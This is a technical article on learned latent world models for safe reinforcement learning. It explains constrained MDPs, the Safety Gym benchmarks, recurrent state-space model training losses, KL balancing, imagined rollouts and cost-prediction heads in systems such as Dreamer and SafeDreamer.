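# Latent World Models for Safe Reinforcement Learning: Training on Imagined Rollouts with Predicted Reward and Cost

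## Why train an agent inside a learned simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that scored well. A world model is a simulator, usually a neural network, that learns from the agent's own recorded experience to predict how an environment responds to actions. Once the model predicts well enough, the agent can do most of its practice inside it, where a collision damages nothing. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning adopted world models largely for this reason, and since about 2022 they have built models that work from camera images and also predict unsafe events.

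A small wheeled robot might have to drive to a marked spot on a floor scattered with obstacles. At every time step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, here a command to its motors. Its policy is the rule that chooses each action from what it has observed. The environment then returns a reward, which is higher if the robot has moved towards the goal. In safe reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a cost, a separate number that is above zero when something unsafe has happened, such as driving into an obstacle. An episode is one run from start to reset, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

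The robot rarely sees everything that matters. An obstacle behind it is out of view, and a single image does not show how fast an object is moving. This is called partial observability, and it means a good policy needs some memory of earlier observations.

### The trouble with trial and error

At the start of training, the policy acts almost at random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of an untrained factory arm that flails and could hit people working nearby. A barrier or an automatic shut-off would keep the arm from hitting anyone, but such simple measures will not always be available for systems that operate in more varied conditions.

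The danger continues after early training. A model-free method trains a policy directly on real interaction, without a world model, and needs a great deal of it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps each and a four-legged one for 100 million. Jayant and Bhatnagar note in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* that a method that needs many interactions will take many hazardous actions during training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei also identify a problem that more tuning will not remove, because model-free methods that store no past experience must keep having accidents to keep learning about them. These methods use each batch of experience for a few updates and then discard it, so once the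 collisions stop, the data no longer contain any signal to avoid them.

Engineers usually avoid this by training in a hand-written simulator, which is probably still the sensible choice where a good one exists. But Ray and colleagues expect hand-built simulators to fall short in very complex systems and wherever people are part of the environment, and they think training in those cases will have to move into the real world. A learned simulator needs recordings instead of hand-written physics. The agent collects some real experience, fits the model to it, improves the policy inside the model, and then collects more experience.

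An agent can train on far more simulated steps than real ones. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes LAMBDA, a system for camera-guided robots in which the agent trains on about 12 million simulated steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps. The paper also points out that if a person has to supervise the robot while it learns, fewer real steps take up less of that person's time.

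### Writing the safety requirement down

A robot can be trained to be careful by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each collision. It is easier to state an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure find the penalty than to set the penalty by hand, because the designer cannot tell before training what collision rate a given penalty will produce. Too small a penalty gives a dangerous policy. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per crash, which makes reckless driving profitable if the fare is high enough. With too large a penalty, the agent may learn nothing.

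The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the formal version of that idea. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all episodes the policy might produce. The number $d$ is the cost limit, which a person chooses. Policies that exceed the limit are ruled out however much reward they earn. The rest are compared only on reward, so a policy gains nothing by being safer than the limit requires. The framework allows several costs with a limit for each, though the main benchmarks add everything unsafe into a single cost. Some papers, including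 Jayant and Bhatnagar's, use a discounted version in which later costs count slightly less.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a single episode can still go far over it. Suppose the limit $d$ is 25. A policy that has nine episodes with no cost and then one with a cost of 250 averages exactly 25, so it satisfies the CMDP's constraint. As and colleagues correctly note that bounding the cost also bounds the probability of harmful events, but how useful that bound is depends on $d$. Since costs are never negative, the probability that an episode's cost reaches $k$ is at most $d/k$. If $d$ is 0.01 and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, at most one episode in a hundred can contain an unsafe step. If $d$ is 25, every episode may contain several, and the bound guarantees only that no more than a tenth of episodes reach a cost of 250.

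Ray and colleagues list some stricter conditions that fit the same framework: a cap on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, a cap on the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or a separate limit for every state the agent can be in. Both LAMBDA and the method of Jayant and Bhatnagar limit only the expected total cost.

Ray and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that the CMDP only moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Somebody still has to define the cost, and a badly defined cost yields an unsafe agent that satisfies its constraint perfectly. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" carries over between tasks in a way that a reward for assembling a particular part does not. The second claim is a conjecture, as they acknowledge,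 and the benchmark tasks do not test it because the designers wrote the costs by hand.

### The benchmark tasks and what researchers measure

Most of the evidence on safe world models comes from Safety Gym and its successor. Both are physics simulations with no physical robot, so a "real" step in this literature normally means one taken in the benchmark environment rather than one generated by the learned model.

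Safety Gym has three ready-made robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with separate controls for turning and driving. Car has two independently driven wheels that it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls per leg, and it must learn to walk before it can do anything else. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a series of target positions. In Button, it touches the lit one of several buttons, and in Push, it pushes a box onto a target.

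The things the robot must avoid behave differently. Hazards are circular areas on the floor that the robot can drive across, but it incurs a cost while inside one. Vases are light objects that it must not touch or shift, and pillars are solid and fixed in place. Gremlins move quickly, so the robot has to predict where they will be. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The default cost is 1 for any step on which something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so a light touch and a hard crash score the same.

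A name like PointGoal1 combines the robot (Point), the task (Goal) and the difficulty level (1). Level 0 has no constraints, level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many. The layout changes randomly at the start of each episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising one route. The robot can receive distance readings like those from a lidar (a laser range sensor) or, as in the LAMBDA experiments, 64×64-pixel images from its own point of view.

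Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* after the software linking it to its physics engine stopped receiving updates in 2021. They kept the three robots, added others, including a racing car and an ant, and made the visual scenes, which had consisted of simple geometric shapes, more realistic.

The usual cost limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which comes from the experiments of Ray and colleagues. It is a research convention, not a safety standard, since a robot that meets it may still do something unsafe on one step in forty. Some papers also depart from it. Jayant and Bhatnagar set their limit at 18 and raised the number of hazards from 10 to 15, so their results are not directly comparable with those of other papers.

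Three measures recur:

- Episode reward is the total reward per episode, averaged over a set of test episodes.
- Episode cost is the total cost per episode, averaged in the same way. Researchers compare it with the limit $d$.
- Cost rate is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of real steps taken, $\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$ for a training run of $N$ steps.

Yarden As and colleagues test the agent for ten episodes without updating the networks, then discard the data. The cost rate includes only costs from training. With 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025 per step.

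### Safe at the end, or safe on the way

A policy can finish training with an episode cost of zero and still have a high cost rate, because episode cost describes only the finished policy, while cost rate averages over every training step. For example, a robot might train for a million steps, incurring a cost of 100 in every episode of the first half and none in the second. Its final episode cost is zero, but the run contains 50,000 unsafe steps, so its cost rate is 0.05, twice the customary level.

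*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark comparisons use only the reward and cost of the final policy. That is enough when a policy is trained in a hand-built simulator and deployed afterwards. But when a robot learns on a real floor, safety during those 50,000 steps is the problem that safe reinforcement learning was supposed to solve.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of the cost rate. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and a long run can average away a very unsafe start. The second weakness matters when comparing methods that need different amounts of data. A model-free run of 10 million steps that kept exactly to the limit throughout would have a cost rate of 0.025 and contain 250,000 unsafe steps. A world-model method that reached the same policy in one million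 steps at the same cost rate would contain 25,000. A robot's owner would arguably care about the total number of unsafe steps, which is worth calculating whenever two runs differ in length.

A world model can therefore reduce harm during training by making training shorter, even if the agent is no more careful at each step. Making the agent careful from the first step is harder. At the end of their paper, As and colleagues list as an open question how to satisfy the constraints during learning and not only afterward. They suggest building in prior knowledge of which states are costly, because a model without it has to learn about unsafe events from data.

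### From world models to safe world models

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to Schmidhuber's early proposal for a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for deep learning in 2018. Their networks learned a compressed description of an environment without labels, and they showed that an agent could train entirely inside the resulting simulation.

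PlaNet followed, also in 2018, and introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a world model whose state combines a recurrent memory with a randomly sampled part. This state is "latent", meaning that it is a compact summary of what the agent has seen and done, used in place of the raw images. PlaNet used the model to run a new search for good actions at each step. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept the RSSM but replaced the search with a policy that learns from imagined rollouts, which are sequences of latent states, actions and rewards generated by the model. Its agent, Dreamer, averaged 823 over 20 image-based control tasks after 5 million real steps, while the best model-free agent averaged 786 after 100 million. DreamerV2 (2020) extended the approach to Atari games, and DreamerV3 (2023) extended it to a much wider range of tasks.

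None of these agents had a cost separate from the reward. The first safe methods to borrow the idea worked with low-dimensional states, meaning short lists of numbers such as positions and distances. Thomas and colleagues (2021) learned a model of such states and penalised unsafe ones within the reward, which required the designer to specify the unsafe states in advance. Jayant and Bhatnagar's MBPPO-Lag (2022) set a limit on a separate cost and used a group of networks as its model, but it did not work with images either.

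LAMBDA (2022) added a cost limit to the RSSM, which extended it to camera input. Safe SLAC (2022) combined a cost limit with a different latent model. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that Safe SLAC does not use its model to plan or to train the policy on imagined experience, so it only partly belongs to the family. Their system adds costs to DreamerV3 and aims for a final episode cost close to zero, well below the customary 25.

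The main Dreamer line no longer uses the RSSM. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and generates future frames by removing noise from them in a few steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field with later additions, lists Dreamer 4 as the most recent variant. The stated reason for the change is that the older architecture is fast and accurate in narrow environments but cannot fit the variety of the real world. However, the new model is slower to sample from.

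Dreamer 4 deals with the danger of training more radically, by not interacting with the environment at all. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, practised inside its model, and became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues cite robots as a motive, since running a partly trained agent in the physical world is often unsafe. But the model predicts rewards and has no separate output for cost. The RSSM used in LAMBDA and SafeDreamer has a longer record of learning under an explicit cost limit.

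## How does a recurrent state-space model learn to predict what happens next?

A recurrent state-space model learns by predicting recorded experience. While the agent acts, it stores its observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer. Training repeatedly takes short sequences from the buffer, runs the model on them, and adjusts the model's networks to reduce the prediction errors. DreamerV3, the agent that SafeDreamer extends, uses 16 sequences of 64 steps for each update (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). After enough training, the model can continue a sequence using actions from the policy, without further observations from the environment.

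### The parts, in the order they run

At every recorded step, the model performs these computations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Recurrent update:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{Posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
\text{Prior:}\quad & \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{Decoder:}\quad & \hat{o}_t \sim p(\hat{o}_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{Reward head:}\quad & \hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
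\text{Continuation head:}\quad & \hat{n}_t \sim p(\hat{n}_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

An observation encoder first compresses the observation $o_t$ into a shorter list of numbers. For camera images, it is a convolutional network, which scans the image for local patterns. For lidar readings and other lists of numbers, a plain multi-layer network is enough.

The recurrent update computes the memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous sample $z_{t-1}$ and the previous action $a_{t-1}$. The function $f$ is usually a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network whose gates control how much of the old memory to keep. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, gave PlaNet a memory of 200 numbers, while the memory in DreamerV3's default model has 8,192.

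The model then computes two distributions over $z_t$, the sampled part of the state. The posterior combines the memory with the encoded observation. The prior uses only the memory, so it serves as a forecast of the posterior. Some papers call the posterior the "representation model" and the prior the "transition model" or "dynamics predictor". On recorded data, the model samples $z_t$ from the posterior. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state.

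The remaining parts are heads, small networks that each predict one quantity from the latent state. The decoder reconstructs the observation, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continuation head predicts the probability that the episode continues. Safe versions add a head that predicts cost. The continuation head matters most in games that can end early. The loss Huang and colleagues give for SafeDreamer has no continuation term, and their test episodes all last 1,000 steps.

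The memory $h_t$ does not depend on the current observation, so the decoder receives information from the current image only through $z_t$. Hafner and colleagues made this a requirement for PlaNet. If the image could reach the decoder another way, the model could reconstruct it perfectly without encoding anything useful in $z_t$, and the prior would have nothing useful to predict.

### Why the state has both memory and chance

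Suppose a gremlin, one of Safety Gym's moving obstacles, passes behind a pillar and may come out on either side. A purely deterministic network produces only one next state from each history. If the recordings contain both outcomes, training pushes that prediction towards a compromise that never occurs in the environment, such as a faint gremlin on each side. A model that samples part of its state can put the gremlin on the left in one rollout and on the right in another.

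An entirely sampled state retains information poorly, because the random draw at each step can lose some of it. A fact that survived each draw with probability 0.95 would survive 50 draws only about 8% of the time. In principle the network could learn to remove the randomness from the parts of the state it has to preserve, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may not find this solution. The deterministic memory can carry information from step to step without sampling it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes $h_t$ as holding the memory and $z_t$ as representing the uncertainty.

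The PlaNet experiments tested this on six simulated control tasks with camera images, comparing the full model with a deterministic version and a fully sampled one. The deterministic and sampled parts both helped on all six tasks, but the sampled part mattered more, and without it the agent did not learn at all. This is a little surprising because the simulator's physics are not random. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the tasks look random to an agent that cannot fully observe the starting state, and that the noise may add a safety margin by favouring plans that still work if outcomes vary slightly. They did not test either explanation. PlaNet chose its actions by search, so the comparison does not directly cover policies trained on imagined rollouts.

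### From likelihood to a training loss

Training should make the recorded data as probable as possible under the model. Let $x_t$ stand for everything the model has to predict at step $t$: the observation $o_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the continuation flag $n_t$, which is 1 until the episode ends. For a sequence of $T$ steps, the log-likelihood of the data is

$$\ln p(x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)\Big],$$

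where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over all the sequences of $z$ that the prior could generate under the recorded actions. Nobody can compute this average exactly. In DreamerV2, $z_t$ consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which makes about $10^{48}$ combinations at a single step. Drawing random sequences from the prior is not much help either, because almost none of them would fit the recording.

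Sequences drawn from the posterior fit much better, since the posterior uses the observations. The average stays correct if each draw gets a weight of $p/q$ to compensate for the change:

$$\ln p(x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)\,\frac{p(z_t \mid h_t)}{q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)}\Big].$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

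$$\ln p(x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p(z_t \mid h_t) - \ln q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\Big].$$

The last two terms average out to minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior. This is a measure of how far two distributions differ,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{z} q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)},$$

which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Each head makes its own prediction from the latent state, so $\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ splits into one term per head. Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

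$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{reconstruction}} \underbrace{-\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{reward}} \underbrace{-\ln p(n_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{continuation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{posterior against prior}}\Big].$$

In the simplest versions, the reconstruction term is the squared error between the real and reconstructed pixels, up to a constant. One sampled sequence of $z$ is enough to estimate the average for each update.

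### Why the divergence makes rollouts possible

The prior appears in this loss only in the KL term. Without that term, the model could still learn to reconstruct images and predict rewards from recorded data, but the prior network would keep its random starting weights.

That would make the model useless as a simulator. An imagined rollout has no observations, so $z_t$ has to come from the prior. The heads and the recurrent update then take this sample as input, but they were trained only on samples from the posterior. Their outputs are reliable only if the prior's samples resemble the posterior's, which is what the KL term trains for.

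The KL term also penalizes the model for taking new information from each image. For the original Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues derived the same loss from a different starting point, the information bottleneck, which aims to keep whatever predicts observations and rewards while taking as little as possible from each image. Details that the prior can already predict from memory add nothing to the KL term, so the model incurs the smallest penalty when it reconstructs an image from what earlier images showed. This encourages it to remember things over long stretches.

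The loss compares the prior with the posterior only one step ahead, while a policy trains on rollouts of about 15 steps. This limitation wouldn't matter if every one-step prediction were perfect, but a model of limited size has to compromise, and the parameters that predict best one step ahead may not predict best over 15 steps. The PlaNet paper proposed latent overshooting, which also trains predictions made several steps earlier. It substantially improved some other designs but made the RSSM slightly worse, and Hafner and colleagues left it out of their final agent.

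### A worked example: is there a hazard ahead?

Suppose that $z_t$ is a single variable with two values, "hazard ahead" and "clear". The current image shows something that looks like a hazard, so the posterior gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. From memory alone, the prior gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226 \text{ nats}.$$

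Gradient descent reduces this number in two ways at once. It raises the prior's 0.6 towards 0.9, so that the model predicts the hazard better next time, and it lowers the posterior's 0.9 towards 0.6, so that the latent state holds less information about the image. On the log-odds scale, the gradient has size $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ for the prior and $0.9 \times 0.1 \times \ln 6 \approx 0.16$ for the posterior. The reconstruction term counteracts the second change, because the decoder cannot reconstruct the hazard correctly if the latent state no longer records it.

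The prior usually cannot match the posterior every time. For example, ten recorded moments might share the same memory $h_t$. In six of them the image shows a hazard and the posterior gives the hazard a probability of 0.9, and in the other four the image looks clear and the posterior gives it 0.1. The prior has to produce one probability for all ten, and the average of the posteriors, 0.58, minimises the average divergence. The divergence still averages about 0.36 nats, which is the information that the image adds and that could not be predicted from memory.

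So a divergence of zero is a bad sign wherever the environment is unpredictable. *NashDreamer* (2026), which applies this kind of model to games with hidden information, uses the divergence to test the model. When a game has a chance event with $K$ equally likely outcomes, such as a shuffled card, a correct model has an average divergence of $\ln K$. For a fair coin toss, this is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. A lower average means that the posterior is missing some information about the outcome.

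### KL balancing and free bits

The extreme case is posterior collapse. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) defines this as the posterior matching the prior, so that a sample from the posterior adds nothing to what the prior could have forecast. The KL term is then at its minimum, but $z_t$ is useless. A milder version is likely early in training, when the prior still forecasts poorly and the KL term pulls good posteriors towards it.

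KL balancing closes the gap between the prior and the posterior mainly by changing the prior. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for DreamerV2. The method computes the divergence twice, once with the posterior held fixed so that only the prior learns, and once with the prior held fixed so that only the posterior learns. It weights the first term by 0.8 and the second by 0.2. In the hazard example, this changes the push on the prior from 0.3 to 0.24 and the push on the posterior from 0.16 to about 0.03. The push on the prior is then more than seven times the push on the posterior, up from about twice.

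DreamerV2 scored higher with balancing than without it on 44 of 55 Atari games, lower on 6, and about the same on 5. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) describes balancing as part of the training objective for a model of teams of agents under a shared cost limit.

Free bits attack collapse from another direction, by making a small amount of divergence cost nothing. DreamerV3 combines the two techniques. With $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ marking the distribution held fixed, its KL losses are

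$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\; \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p\,]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\; \mathrm{KL}[\,q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big),$$

and the full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ contains the reconstruction, reward and continuation terms. Once the divergence at a step falls below 1 nat, both KL losses are constant and stop influencing the networks. Training then concentrates on the predictions, and the posterior can take in about one yes-or-no fact per step without any penalty. PlaNet and the first Dreamer had a more generous allowance of 3 nats.

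The original form of free bits gave each dimension of the latent variable its own allowance so that none would go unused, whereas Dreamer applies its floor to the total. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) states that the 1-nat floor is applied after summing over all the categorical variables, so individual variables can still go unused.

The floor can leave errors in hazard prediction uncorrected. In the hazard example the divergence is 0.226 nats, so if that variable were the whole latent state, DreamerV3 would leave the prior at 0.6 indefinitely. Even if the image showed a hazard with certainty, a prior probability of 0.37 would go uncorrected, because $-\ln 0.37$ is just under the floor of 1 nat. In a real model the other variables add to the divergence, and in a busy scene the total may well stay above the floor. The DreamerV3 experiments had no hazards or cost limits,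 so they don't show how often this matters.

Neither technique follows from the likelihood bound, and the loss is no longer a strict bound on anything useful once they are added, but they have practical benefits. DreamerV2 needed a KL weight of 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for continuous control, because detailed 3D scenes need strong simplification, while in some games a few pixels can be decisive. Hafner and colleagues found that combining free bits with a small weight on the posterior's side removed the need for this adjustment, and DreamerV3 uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks. When they removed its stabilising techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, the KL objective mattered most.

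DreamerV3 also limits how confident the prior can be. If the prior assigns almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the posterior, the divergence between them becomes very large, and Hafner and colleagues had seen such spikes in earlier experiments. They therefore mix 1% of a uniform distribution into both the posterior and the prior. Each value of a two-valued variable then has a probability of at least 0.005, which caps the variable's divergence at about 5.2 nats.

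### Gaussian and categorical latents

In PlaNet and the first Dreamer, on which LAMBDA builds, $z_t$ is a list of 30 continuous numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian, or bell curve. DreamerV2 replaced them with 32 categorical variables, each taking one of 32 values. SafeDreamer inherits this kind of discrete variable from DreamerV3.

The gremlin behind the pillar shows why a categorical latent variable might help. Suppose a continuous latent variable is close to −1 when the gremlin appears on the left and close to +1 when it appears on the right, and both happen equally often. The best single bell curve for the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. About 38% of its samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where they match neither outcome. A categorical prior can give each side a probability of one half.

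This argument is exact only for one variable at a time. DreamerV3's prior draws its variables independently given $h_t$. If one variable encodes the gremlin's side and another its direction of travel, the prior can get both sets of probabilities right and still pair the left side with a direction that only occurs on the right. The part of the KL loss that trains the posterior helps by favoring image encodings that independent draws can predict.

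Categorical variables make it harder to pass gradients back through the sampling step, which is necessary to train the networks before it. A Gaussian sample is a mean plus scaled noise, so it shifts smoothly with the mean, but a categorical sample stays the same under most small changes in the probabilities and then jumps. DreamerV2 therefore uses straight-through gradients. The sample goes forward through the model, but the gradient calculation treats it as though it were the probabilities. These gradients are slightly wrong on average, but they work well enough.

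In the Atari comparison, categorical variables did better than Gaussian ones on 42 of 55 games, worse on 8, and about the same on 5. Hafner and colleagues say they do not know why. Besides the argument about multiple outcomes, they suggest that a code with only 32 active entries out of 1,024 may generalise better, that the straight-through method may keep gradients from growing too large or vanishing, and that distinct values may suit abrupt changes in Atari games, such as entering a new room.

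### What reconstruction contributes

Learning to reconstruct images shapes the latent state, even though the agent has no direct use for the images themselves. Rewards are often too rare to provide much training signal. A recording of a thousand steps may contain only a handful of informative rewards, whereas every image contains thousands of pixels to predict.

Experiments strongly support training latent states to reconstruct images. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from influencing DreamerV2's latent states, performance fell on 51 of 55 Atari games. Stopping the reward loss had a much smaller effect, lowering scores on 22 games and raising them on 15. In the original Dreamer, learning from rewards alone was not enough. An alternative that matched latent states to images without reconstructing them solved about half of the tasks, and later work has developed other models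 without a decoder. Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss also strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce its costs.

But a pixel loss weights each object by its size in the image, which may have little to do with its importance. DreamerV2 did badly at the Atari game Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. A model can omit the ball with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. A small or distant obstacle could plausibly disappear from a robot's latent state in the same way unless another part of the loss gave it more weight.

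### An imagined rollout, step by step

Once the model has had some training, it can generate practice material for the policy. A rollout goes as follows:

1. Take a recorded sequence from the replay buffer and run the model along it, with its observations, up to some step $t$. This gives the memory $h_t$ and a sample $z_t$ from the posterior.
2. Give this latent state to the policy and sample an action $a_t$ from its output. The action in the recording no longer plays any part.
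3. Compute the next memory, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t)$.
4. Sample $z_{t+1}$ from the prior $p(z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1})$, since there is no observation for the posterior to use.
5. Apply the reward and continuation heads, and the cost head if there is one, to the new latent state and store their predictions.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new latent state, and stop when the rollout reaches the imagination horizon, usually 15 steps.

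Starting rollouts from recorded observations keeps them close to situations the agent has actually been in. It also lets the agent practise from the middle of an episode. For example, a robot that once came within a few centimetres of a hazard can start hundreds of rollouts from that moment and try a different action in each.

Suppose that in one of these situations the prior gives "hazard ahead" a probability of 0.6 at the first imagined step. Out of 1,000 rollouts that reach this point, about 600 will contain the hazard and about 400 will not. When the hazard is sampled, that value goes into the next recurrent update, so the memory can keep the hazard in place for the remaining steps. The policy therefore trains on both outcomes in the proportions the prior assigns them. If the hazard is really there 90% of the time, the policy will train with it a third less often than it should.

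To account for episodes that might end early, the continuation head predicts the chance of continuing at each step. A rollout can run past a predicted end because training weights each later step by the probability that the episode would have lasted that long. If the head predicts a 0.9 chance of continuing at each of two steps, whatever follows gets 0.81 of its normal weight. The world model's parameters stay fixed while the policy trains, so the policy cannot improve its score by changing the model.

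None of these steps uses the decoder, because the policy, the heads and the recurrent update all take the latent state as input. Without the decoder, rollouts take very little compute. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, while PlaNet's latent state has 230. DreamerV2 could run 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor, one from each step of a batch of 50 sequences of 50 steps. Over a full Atari run, its policy learned from 468 billion imagined states and 50 million real inputs, a ratio of nearly 10,000 to one.

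If people want to look at a rollout, the decoder can turn its latent states into pictures afterwards. He, León and Belardinelli (2021) note this benefit in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, though they describe the decoder as "not strictly needed". Their agent uses an RSSM to look ahead for safety violations. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five real frames and a list of actions, then decoded its next 45 predictions into recognisable video of mazes and a walking robot.

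Good pictures do not guarantee that the latent state contains what matters, so it is better to test the latent state directly. For PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues froze the trained model and fitted small networks to recover the simulator's true positions and velocities from predicted latent states. Most of this information stayed accurate beyond the 12 steps that PlaNet plans ahead. Obstacles may be harder to keep track of than the robot's own body. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on one driving model, using a detector trained to recognise obstacles from posterior states. Given one state with an obstacle and one without, the detector gave the one with the obstacle the higher score 85% of the time on posterior states, but only 71% after 15 imagined steps.

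## How does the model learn to predict unsafe events?

The model learns to predict unsafe events from recorded examples, much as it learns to predict rewards. The replay buffer stores the cost that the environment issued at each step. A small network called the cost head learns to predict this number from the latent state, and a second network, the cost critic, estimates future cost.

### The cost head

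SafeDreamer adds a single term to the loss of the recurrent state-space model. With $q$ for the posterior, $p$ for the prior and $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ for the distribution held fixed, Huang and colleagues minimise

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, & 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p\big)\\
& - \ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \underbrace{\ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{cost}} \,\Big].
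\end{aligned}
$$

The KL term that trains the posterior has a weight of 0.1, and the one that trains the prior has a weight of 0.5. The observation, reward and cost terms each have a weight of 1.

Suppose the cost is always 0 or 1 and the head outputs a probability $\hat{p}_t$ that the step is unsafe. The cost term is then $-\ln \hat{p}_t$ on an unsafe step and $-\ln(1-\hat{p}_t)$ on a safe one. For example, a step with a collision adds 4.6 to the loss if the head assigns it a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if the head assigns it 90%.

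In Shmueli and Shperberg's model for teams of agents, the heads predict the cost as a plain number, which can be slightly negative. They also take the next memory, $h_{t+1}$, as input because it contains information about the action just taken, which can affect the cost. For tasks with low-dimensional inputs, Huang and colleagues calculate the cost from reconstructed sensor readings instead of using the cost head directly.

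### What a latent state can leave out

The cost term also shapes the latent state, because its gradients pass through the cost head into the encoder and the recurrent update. Shmueli and Shperberg argue that without a cost head, nothing trains the latent state to encode cost, so a cost critic would lack the information it needs. This slightly overstates the problem for camera input, since hazards are part of the image and the decoder has to reconstruct them. But omitting a small obstacle barely raises the reconstruction loss, as with the one-pixel ball in Video Pinball.

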